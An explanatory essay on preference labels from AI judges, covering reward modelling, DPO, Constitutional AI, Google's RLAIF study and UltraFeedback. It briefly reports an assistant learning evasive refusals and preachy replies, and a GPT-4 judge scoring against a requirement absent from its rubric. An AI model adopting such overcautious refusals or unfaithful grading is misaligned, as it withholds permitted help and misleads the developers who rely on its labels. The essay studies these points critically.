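# Whose preferences are carried by preference labels generated with AI judges

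## What a preference label is and how an AI model comes to write one

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has only been pretrained. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

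To turn such a model into an assistant, developers have to convey which responses are better. For most purposes nobody can write down a rule for "better", but comparing two responses is much easier. A preference label records one such comparison by marking one of two responses to the same prompt as the better one. People wrote most of these labels at first, but language models now write many of them, including those in widely used public datasets such as UltraFeedback. These datasets are still called preference data, although it is no longer obvious whose preferences they carry. The candidates include the people who wrote the labelling model's instructions, the people whose earlier ratings trained it, and the people who wrote the text it learned from. The labels may also carry nobody's preferences in particular.

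### From one label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, uses a pair of responses from PRISM as an example. PRISM is a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

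The training data records that judgement only as a prompt, two responses and a mark beside one of them. Accuracy may have been the reason for the choice, since Zuma left office in 2018. But GPT-4's answer is also longer and more cautious, and the label is equally consistent with a preference for length or caution.

Most methods of learning from such labels rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

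P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r(y) is a hidden score for the quality of a response to the given prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. If one score is two points higher, that response has an 88% chance. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101, so only the differences between scores are identifiable. This means that unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine the differences uniquely.

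A reward model learns r from preference labels. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the labelled pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. After training, the reward model can score any response, including those no labeller saw. Developers use these scores as the target for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI model provides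 the labels or gives the scores directly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the labels directly, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

The letters w and l stand for the winning and losing responses. π(w) is the winner's probability under the model in training, and π₀(w) is its probability under a frozen reference copy. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The derivation starts from the reinforcement learning objective with its penalty. For the model that maximizes this objective, a response's score equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels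 and the model's own probabilities serve as the reward. Each training step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Neither loss includes a variable for the labeller. Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula assumes all the labels come from a single preference mechanism, no matter who gave them, which is false of any real group of people. A single AI judge with fixed instructions fits this assumption somewhat better, but only because it is one labeller instead of many.

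### When a model does the comparing

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores responses, usually under written instructions. Lambert describes the usual set-up, in which the dataset's builder assembles a text containing the prompt, two responses marked A and B, and one or more principles. A principle is a sentence about what counts as better, and a set of principles is a constitution. With earlier models, the text ended with "The answer is:", and the builder's program checked whether the judge gave a higher probability to "A" or "B" as the next word. Now the judge more often writes out some reasoning before naming its choice. In both cases, the output goes into the dataset in the same form as a human label, and the training code treats AI and human labels alike.

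Since late 2024 many developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces an instruction for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for grading answers to a science question, given a reference answer. The model gives desirable criteria a weight from 1 to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. Another model can then grade responses against the list. In this process, people write the instruction for producing the criteria rather than the criteria themselves.

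Price explains much of the change. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data as "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is random error that largely averages out over many labels, while bias is error in the same direction every time, so a larger dataset only repeats it. The rule is useful to engineers, but it doesn't specify whose judgement bias should be measured against.

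The principles people write for labellers only partly determine whose preferences a label carries. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three principles apply, which are to be accurate about medical concerns, refer the user to experts, and reduce anxiety. A labeller who puts reducing anxiety first can favour a response that tells the user to relax and sleep, while one who puts referral first will favour a response that sends the user to a doctor. The principles don't include a ranking, so the labeller has to supply one. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges in court, and observe that AI feedback moves it from people to models. If an AI judge's instructions don't rank the principles, its ranking must come from its training or from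 accidents of wording.

### The people behind a label

Even human labels have more than one source. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and discusses whom the model was aligned to. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, wrote the labels and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. The researchers also shaped the labels by writing the contractors' instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts.

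An AI judge takes the contractors' place in this arrangement and brings its own history with it. The people who can influence an AI label are therefore more numerous:

- Writers of prompts decide what the labels are about. If nobody asks about South African politics, the dataset will hold no judgement on it.
- Writers of principles, and of the judge's other instructions, decide which qualities the judge should look for. With rubrics they may only decide how another model should word those qualities.
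- Authors of the judge's pretraining text supply, without knowing it, much of the usage from which the judge learned what words like "harmful" and "helpful" cover.
- Raters who trained the judge rewarded some kinds of answer over others before the dataset's builder wrote a single instruction. Where AI labels trained the judge, this whole list applies again to those earlier labels.
- Builders of the dataset choose the judge, the models that produce the candidate responses, and the scoring rule that turns the judge's output into a label.

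The builders are easy to overlook because they need not judge any responses themselves. Buyl and colleagues count the developers who select or design the labellers among those who shape the outcome. That choice matters more with AI judges than with people, because replacing one contractor out of forty changes only a fraction of the labels, while replacing the AI judge may change any of them.

### Three ways to carry a preference

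Being on that list is one way for a person's preference to be in a label. In this causal sense, a label carries someone's preference if different choices by that person could have led to a different label. The amount of influence varies. If the principle for the South African pair were "choose the shorter response" instead of "choose the more accurate response", the label would probably flip, so the writer of the principle strongly influences it. The author of one web page in the pretraining text has almost no influence, although all such authors together have a great deal.

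In the matching sense, a label carries someone's preference if they would choose the same answer when shown the pair, even if they did nothing to cause the label. For example, a voter in Durban who has never heard of PRISM may well prefer the answer that names Ramaphosa, in which case a label favouring that answer matches her preference. Helping to cause a label doesn't guarantee a match either. Someone who wrote a principle about harm may be dismayed to find the judge using it to favour needless refusals.

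Matching also requires that the person have a preference to match. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that human labellers always have one. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to sort responses to labelling tasks into four kinds. Some come from people who have no view but answer because the task requires it. Others come from people who construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, and might construct a different one tomorrow. Some reflect faults in the measurement, as when one labeller reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". The rest are genuine preferences, which tend to stay stable over time and when the question is reworded. Using PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labellers and found that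 the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences, and the South African pair is probably one of them. But a human label on a question of values, such as whether a response is politically neutral, may be close to random, so an AI label that matches it may not reflect a stable preference. Their results also weaken the idea that human data is low in bias, because the inconsistency they measured pushed ratings in a particular direction. The same filtering moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

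In the remaining sense, standing, a label carries someone's preference if they have a right to a say in how the model behaves and the label represents their views. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, takes "standing" from law, where it means the right to take part in a case, and uses it for having one's views counted in the process that sets an AI system's ethics. He separates it from measurement (how to find out what those people's views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). His main argument is that designers cannot hand these decisions to the AI system, since any process for settling who counts must begin with some group that already counts. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. If designers choose an ethical view and build it in, on Baum's account they alone have standing.

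Evidence that a group influenced preference labels, or agrees with them, can't establish that the group has standing to set them. Ouyang and colleagues set out in detail whose choices had shaped InstructGPT, but declined to claim that researchers, contractors or customers were "the right source of preferences".

### What the labeller is for

Which sense matters depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three purposes for human labels, which developers tend to conflate.

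In the extension model, labellers stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good labeller answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to one who disagrees with them. In the evidence model, labellers inform the designers about something independent of the designers' wishes, either a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as which words it finds offensive. In the authority model, labellers have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and thinks they can acquire this right provided that they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to their having it.

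Each model leads him to different advice on how to collect labels:

| Purpose of the labels | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own labels, or labellers against each other | One verdict per pair usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Labellers against each other | One verdict per pair usually suffices |
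| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check fits, since members of a community differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | A moral question, with majority rule as a starting point |

InstructGPT falls mostly under extension. Its designers wrote the instructions and also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That suited their purpose, but it would have been the wrong way to learn what the public thinks. Coyne argues that extension and authority are never compatible, because selecting people who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority needs. He thinks extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards. The one exception is when the designers want precisely to follow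 the community's view of harm, or the facts, because a labeller who tracks that target also serves the designers.

Coyne finds a mixture of the same purposes in RLAIF, although it has no human labellers. His main case is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's form of RLAIF, in which a model (the judge) applies written principles to responses. The designers' choice of principles counts as extension, because the principles are specific enough to encode some of what the designers want. Human labellers often get only a vague instruction such as "avoid harmfulness", which encodes very little. To decide whether a principle applies to a response, the judge draws on its pretraining text for the meaning of the words and for intuitions about their use. This step counts as evidence, or perhaps authority, depending on what the judge draws on. Coyne considers such a mixture often incoherent when the labellers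 are human.

Coyne's charge of incoherence seems too strong for some principles, by his own exception. A designer who writes "choose the less offensive response" may want the ordinary meaning of "offensive", and a judge that has learned ordinary usage is a reasonable tool for that. The authority reading looks weaker. Nobody selected the people who wrote the pretraining text to represent the public, and designers don't agree to be bound by those people just by using a judge, so both of Coyne's conditions fail. Coyne also attributes the judge's intuitions to pretraining, but most judges now in use were later trained on preference labels too, and the raters behind those labels may have changed what the judge treats as offensive.

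"Carry" has a different sense in each of the three models. Under extension, labels carry the designers' preferences if they match what the designers prefer. The designers' instructions are a means to that match, and a judge that reached the same verdicts without instructions would serve them equally well. Extension assumes that the designers have the standing to decide, which Coyne finds acceptable for matters such as tone, where the product is theirs and no one else has a strong claim.

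If a label is used as evidence of a community's views, it must match those views and have some causal connection to them, because designers can't infer anything about the next case from a label that matches by luck. A label used as evidence about facts doesn't need to carry anyone's preference in any of the three senses. If the label on the South African pair is meant to record which answer is correct, it should depend only on who holds the office.

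Authority requires both standing and causation. A judge that predicted the public's choices perfectly would satisfy the matching sense, but the public would still have no say, just as an assembly has not voted when someone accurately forecasts its vote. Coyne recommends the authority model for politically contested questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its labels as the verdict of experts or the public while keeping most of the control, so that responsibility for harm appears to move elsewhere.

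An AI label can come closer to meeting the demand for authority if people with standing write the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne discusses, an outside group chosen to be representative writes them, and the judge extends that group's decisions instead of the designers'. But the judge still has the discretion that Buyl and colleagues describe. If two of the group's principles favor different responses and the group has not ranked those principles, the judge's training determines the label, and the group had no say in that training.

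## Who decided what in three AI-labelled datasets

An AI judge's training settles whatever its instructions leave open, so it matters how much a dataset's builders left open. Three projects from 2022 and 2023 are documented in enough detail to work this out step by step: Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a Google study of RLAIF, and UltraFeedback, which researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere built for developers of open models. The judges they used are long out of date, but later datasets still copy their procedures.

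### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which responses were harmful. Their prompts were attempts to bait a model into producing harmful content. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these for earlier projects, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335 from examples.

The candidate responses came from a model already trained once on written principles. To produce the data for that training, an assistant answered a prompt, criticized its own answer under a randomly chosen instruction, and rewrote it. Given a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app. After the criticism, it advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, and the resulting model wrote a pair of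 responses to each of the 182,831 prompts.

For each pair of responses, a program drew one principle at random from a list of sixteen. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judge received a few worked examples that the researchers had prepared, then the conversation, the principle and the two responses. The program took the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. If the judge gave "A" 60% and "B" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the label was 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

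A label of this kind is called a soft label, and it changes what the reward model learns. Write p for the share that goes to A, and d for the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is then

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

and it is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.75 pulls the two scores to about 1.1 points apart, and a label of 0.6 to about 0.4. An ordinary "hard" label is the case p = 1, where no finite gap is wide enough and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect the reason is that the judge's probabilities were well calibrated, so that a choice it gave 75% was right about 75% of the time. They measured this on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked themselves, so "right" here means that the judge agreed with Anthropic's staff.

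In discussing discretion, Buyl and colleagues asked who ranks the principles when they conflict. In this dataset nobody does, because the principle is drawn at random. Suppose eight of the sixteen principles would lead the judge to give A 0.9, and the other eight 0.3. Each prompt gets only one comparison, so the label favours A or B depending on the draw. The reward model is not given the principle used. Over many similar pairs it learns the average, 0.6, as if somebody had decided to weight all sixteen equally. If several principles overlap, their common theme gets extra weight, whether or not the writers intended this.

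A small group of researchers at one company wrote the principles. They say that they chose them "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. One episode shows their influence. Assistants trained for too long became harsh or preachy, and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. They judged this by reading samples and give no measurement, but the apparent improvement is what one would expect when each principle governs about 11,000 labels.

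The reward model learned from 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so crowdworkers still decided about 43% of the comparisons. Because the two sets cover different questions and different prompts, how the reward model trades helpfulness against harm depends partly on their proportions, which the researchers chose.

The judge's training differed between experiments. In the main version, the judge was a model with pretraining only, so no earlier raters had influenced its harmlessness labels. This fits Coyne's account, in which the judge draws its sense of words like "harmful" from pretraining text. In a second version, the judge was asked to reason before choosing. Bai and colleagues used an assistant already trained on crowdworkers' helpfulness labels for this, because it reasoned better in writing. People who had rated only helpfulness therefore had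 some influence on the harmlessness labels. The reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, with probabilities near 0 or 1, and training on those labels made the assistant's responses more extreme. The researchers then forced every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so they largely set the strength of each preference, while the judge still chose the preferred response.

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections, so they did not intend the AI labels to reproduce the human harmlessness labels that Anthropic already had. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, such as "I can't answer that", and an earlier assistant had learned to give them. The researchers told the people testing the new models to prefer an explanation to an evasion when two responses were equally harmless. This is extension in Coyne's sense, because the designers corrected labels that didn't match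 what they wanted. It is unclear whether the crowdworkers themselves preferred evasion. The researchers note that they had asked workers to pick the more harmful response at each step instead of the more harmless one, and that this may have contributed to the result.

### Google's RLAIF study

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used human labels as the target for its AI labels. The Google researchers took comparisons that people had already labelled, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had a model label them again. The usual judge was PaLM 2 Large, which had learned to follow instructions from examples but had not been through reinforcement learning.

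The labelling prompt had up to four parts. It began with a preamble that either simply asked which response was better or described the task in detail, in the style of instructions for human raters. Some versions then gave worked examples. Next came the text and the two responses, followed by an ending such as "Preferred Response=". As in Constitutional AI, the label was soft, calculated from the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. When the researchers wanted reasoning first, they asked the judge to consider each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then fed its explanation back to it before asking for the choice. The researchers therefore named three of the qualities that should count, but left the judge to weigh them.

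The order of the responses also affected the judge's scores, especially when the judge was a smaller model. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives a response 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. If a judge gives 0.7 to whichever response comes first, each response gets 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so the label is 0.5. Averaging cancels a bias towards one position, but a bias towards long answers or a certain style stays in the label because it is the same in both orders.

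Human raters influenced these labels through the choice of prompt. For each task, the researchers tried several prompts on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons and used the one that led the judge to agree most often with the human labels. The summary sample included only comparisons on which the human rater had been highly confident. The judge was not trained on any rater's labels at this stage, but if the raters had liked shorter summaries, the researchers might have chosen a different prompt to label the whole dataset. The summary raters had worked for OpenAI and the dialogue raters for Anthropic, so two other companies' labelling instructions had some effect on Google's AI labels.

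In another variant, Lee and colleagues did without preference labels. While the student model was training, the judge rated each of its responses from 1 to 10, and the rating served directly as the reward. The program did not take the single most likely number. It weighted every number by its probability:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The program then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1. Using the judge's scores directly avoids a known problem with reward models, which learn from the student's early responses and become less reliable as the student changes. The procedure also produces no dataset of labels that an outsider could later compare with people's choices. In the helpful-dialogue experiment, the judge and the student began as the same model, so apart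 from the influence of the rating prompt's wording, the preferences the student learned were already present in some form in its own weights.

### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for all the annotation in *UltraFeedback*, a dataset first released in 2023. They observe that preference data "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators", and that most people assume the annotators are human. The dataset begins with 63,967 instructions from six earlier collections. Some came from people who had shared their conversations with ChatGPT, and some from older language tasks and tests of truthfulness. 10,000 came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a model also partly decided what to ask.

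For every instruction, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 responses in all. The pool ranged from Alpaca-7B, a small, early imitation of OpenAI's models, to GPT-4. The researchers included several sizes of the same model families so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad responses and the labels would not simply reward a style.

To vary the responses further, the researchers gave each model a principle to follow while answering. These principles have a different function from those of Constitutional AI. Under one, the model had to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I guess" and "probably", and under another it had to end with a percentage for its confidence. The researchers wrote one principle by hand for each aspect of quality, and GPT-4 used each as an example to write ten more. GPT-4 thus wrote most of the principles,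 but they affected only the responses to be compared. The researchers supplied the standard for comparing them in a separate set of scoring rubrics.

The rubrics describe what earns a score from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response admits what it doesn't know) and helpfulness. For instruction-following, a response gets 1 if it is irrelevant, 3 if it meets only the goal or only the restrictions, or slightly misses both, and 5 if it meets every requirement. GPT-4 scored all four responses together, one aspect at a time, and wrote a reason for each score.

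In one published case, the judge added a requirement that was not in the rubric. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4's own two-paragraph response said that views vary, that many experts recommend taking it with a meal containing fat, and that morning may be better than night. It received 4 for instruction-following, while a much longer response from Llama 2 70B, with a numbered list and repeated advice to see a professional, received 5. The judge's stated reason for the lower score was that the shorter answer could have given more detail about the factors involved. The rubric for instruction-following mentions goals, formats and restrictions but not detail, and the user had asked only for the consensus.

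The scores are not yet a preference label. Somebody has to combine them, and Cui and colleagues took the plain average. The following scores are invented, but they show what depends on that choice:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 4 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Honesty | 4 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Plain average | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| Average with helpfulness counted twice | 4.0 | 4.2 |

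A has the higher plain average, but counting helpfulness twice puts B ahead with the same GPT-4 scores. If helpfulness has weight w and the other aspects have weight 1, the weighted totals are 14 + 3w for A and 11 + 5w for B, so the label flips once w exceeds 1.5. Equal weights are also a choice. They give half the total weight to two closely related aspects, truthfulness and honesty, which cover whether the response is accurate and candid about its limits. A builder who had treated these as one aspect would have given them a third.

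UltraFeedback's builders did not include a score for safety, so safety has a weight of zero in its labels. Cui and colleagues warn that models trained on the dataset could still behave badly if users provoke them. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) used three other reward models to rescore 500 random pairs from a version of UltraFeedback with one preferred response per prompt. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model trained on safety judgements agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. *Helpful or Safe?* interprets this as evidence that the labels encode a particular trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But agreement would also be close to 50% if the labels mostly ignored safety, and a dataset with few dangerous prompts gives a safety model little basis for ranking responses. Under either interpretation, UltraFeedback's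 labels are a poor guide to what someone who cares most about safety would choose.

### From scores to one label per prompt

Most people who train on UltraFeedback use a "binarized" version instead of the four scores. It has one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, which suits DPO. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made the best-known one at the company Hugging Face to train a small chat model. According to their paper, *Zephyr*, they took the response with the highest average score as the winner and picked the loser at random from the other three. They didn't always use the lowest-scoring response as the loser because they wanted more variety and a harder learning task. The version is still used in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which describes it as 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing.

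This step discards much of the information in GPT-4's scores. A response that wins by a quarter of a point gets the same label as one that wins by three points. If the randomly chosen loser has the same score as the winner, the label records a preference that isn't in GPT-4's scores.

In late 2023 Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the preferred responses by score and found that some of those at the top were bad. Besides the four aspect scores, UltraFeedback contains a critique of every response, written by GPT-4 in the role of a teacher and ending with an overall score from 1 to 10. In the examples Argilla examined, the critique was highly negative but the overall score was 10. Argilla reported the fault and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. It also said that Tunstall and colleagues had chosen their winners by this overall score, a claim that conflicts with the *Zephyr* paper's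 description.

Argilla then rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four aspect scores and left out ties. *Introducing Notus*, Argilla's post about the model it trained on the result, says that the preferred response changed for around 30,000 of about 63,000 prompts. The 2,000 faulty scores could account for at most about 7% of those changes. The rest must come mainly from the difference between the two kinds of score, including cases where several responses tied for the top score and the program had to pick one. GPT-4 gave both kinds, but it gave the aspect scores when it saw four responses side by side and the overall score when it saw one response alone.

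Nearly half of the winners changed when someone used a different column of the data, even though the instructions, responses and judge stayed the same. This change would hardly have shown up in the usual tests. The models trained on the two versions differed by less than one percentage point on AlpacaEval and by 0.04 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, two tests of chat quality that also use GPT-4 as the judge.

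A dataset's name is also not enough to identify who labelled it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, kept UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but replaced GPT-4's labels with those of a much smaller model, PairRM, so that all the datasets in their experiments would reflect the same preferences. A model trained on their version learns from UltraFeedback's text but not from GPT-4's judgements of it.

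### The raters behind the judge

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. They used the students' answers only to measure how often GPT-4 agreed with them, not to change any scores. Any human ratings that shaped the labels must have done so earlier, through the training of GPT-4 or of the models that wrote the responses.

Human raters may also have influenced the labels through the training of the models that wrote the responses. Llama 2's chat models scored higher for honesty than their overall standing would suggest, and Cui and colleagues attribute this to their training on human preferences. If that is correct, the people who rated responses for Meta, Llama's developer, taught the models to answer in a way that GPT-4 rewarded, and so affected which responses won without influencing GPT-4's judging.

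Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4 as a model trained with RLHF, so OpenAI's raters had helped shape which responses the judge favoured before it was given a rubric. The most detailed account of OpenAI's raters is the company's own paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which reports that contractors compared responses to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves because customers of the older GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Later prompts came mostly from customers, with no more than 200 from any one account. Almost half of them asked for a piece of writing, and about an eighth were open questions.

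OpenAI also had contractors who had produced none of the training data compare the models' answers. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced the data. This is some evidence that the labels did not just record forty people's quirks. But the new contractors were doing the same job for the same company and were not very different from the old ones. OpenAI called for more work on broader groups and on prompts that people disagree about. The paper describes InstructGPT as reflecting the preferences of one particular group, chiefly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

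None of this identifies the people who rated responses for GPT-4. The InstructGPT paper appeared a year before GPT-4 and describes models built on GPT-3. In that year, OpenAI could have changed its contractors, their instructions, or the share of labels that came from people. Cui and colleagues state which model they used as the judge but not whose ratings had trained it, and Argilla's comparison of models lists the training method of GPT-4 Turbo, the next version, as a question mark. The claim that UltraFeedback carries the preferences of about forty contractors is therefore a guess.

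The three projects leave different contributors unnamed. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge had no preference raters, so the unnamed contributors are the people who wrote its pretraining text. PaLM 2 had learned from example instructions and answers, so its unnamed contributors also include whoever wrote or selected those examples. For GPT-4, they are people whose job was to compare responses. Their omission matters most because UltraFeedback used GPT-4 for the same task.

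### The same four aspects in 2026

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) kept UltraFeedback's four aspects and their equal weights but changed the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system built at ETH Zurich for making new preference datasets. It takes responses from 30 openly available models in 12 families, none of which existed when Cui and colleagues chose the models for UltraFeedback. A large language model again scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the highest average is again preferred. Melikidze and colleagues tested several judges, prompts and scoring methods before settling on their set-up. They say that they don't aim to replace human judgement fully, and that they used a model so that they could compare ways of choosing pairs at a large scale.

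Those ways of choosing pairs are the new part. Scoring many responses to every prompt is expensive, so the system chooses two for the judge to compare. A reward model trained on the labels so far predicts a score for each response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. One of the methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap between scores. If one response has a predicted score of 2.0 give or take 0.5, and another has 0.5 give or take 1.0, the gap could be as large as 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3.0. The judge compares the chosen pair, and the reward model is trained on its answer in the next round.

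This gives the judge a second kind of influence, because its earlier labels help determine which responses it compares later. A tendency in its first rounds of labels can therefore affect what the rest of the dataset is about. But most judges would probably agree on pairs with a wide gap in quality, so the choice of judge may matter less for each label. Melikidze and colleagues found that datasets made this way could match or beat those from older methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

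One of the methods that the ETH Zurich researchers compared with their own uses no judge. It pairs a response from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model of the same family about fifty times smaller, and marks the larger model's response as preferred. Developers have used this approach to train recent open models, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. In the researchers' experiments, it gave the best average results of all the methods when the student was trained with DPO, but reward models trained on its labels did worse than those trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a judge.

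Labels of this kind come closest to carrying the preferences of nobody in particular. Most readers would probably choose the larger model's answer in most cases, so the labels may match many people's preferences. But they rest only on the developer's assumption that bigger models write better answers. When the small model gives the correct answer and the large one does not, the label is wrong, and the error goes unnoticed because no person or model has read the two responses.

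## How often AI labels match human labels

To test whether AI labels match what readers would choose, researchers have people and an AI judge label the same pairs and count how often the labels agree. This agreement rate measures only whether AI labels "carry" people's preferences in the sense of matching them. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers used, whether they allowed ties, and whose labels they compared.

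### GPT-4 and three students

Three students compared 400 pairs of responses to check GPT-4, UltraFeedback's judge. They could choose either response or call a tie, so guessing evenly among the options would produce 33% agreement. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Each rate has a margin of error of about five points, so GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another.

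Cui and colleagues also compared each of the four judges with the majority vote of the other three. They report 68.6% agreement for GPT-4 and between 60.3% and 63.3% for the students, and conclude that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences". But GPT-4 was scored against three students, while each student was scored against two students and GPT-4. A fair test would score GPT-4 and a student against the same people, which would have required a fourth student.

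The 68.6% is also not directly comparable to the 54.7–58.1% among single students, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one person. Suppose there are no ties, and every rater independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of three picks the popular response about 90% of the time, so a fourth rater agrees with it on 74% of pairs, six points more, despite being no better than the others.

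Averages can hide disagreement too. On the 266 pairs where at least two students gave the same verdict, Cui and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 and the students preferred the researchers' own models to a rival. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students, because larger differences on individual test sets mostly cancelled out. GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students' on one of the three test sets and about 15 points higher on another.

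### Google's comparison of the trained models

In Google's RLAIF study, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs of summaries. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate that people agreed with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, and wrote that the model "performs well in absolute terms". The comparison somewhat favors the model, because its sample included only high-confidence pairs, while the human estimate covers the whole dataset. The 78.0% is also the best result from eleven prompts, although the plainest prompt reached 76.1%. On dialogue, the best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

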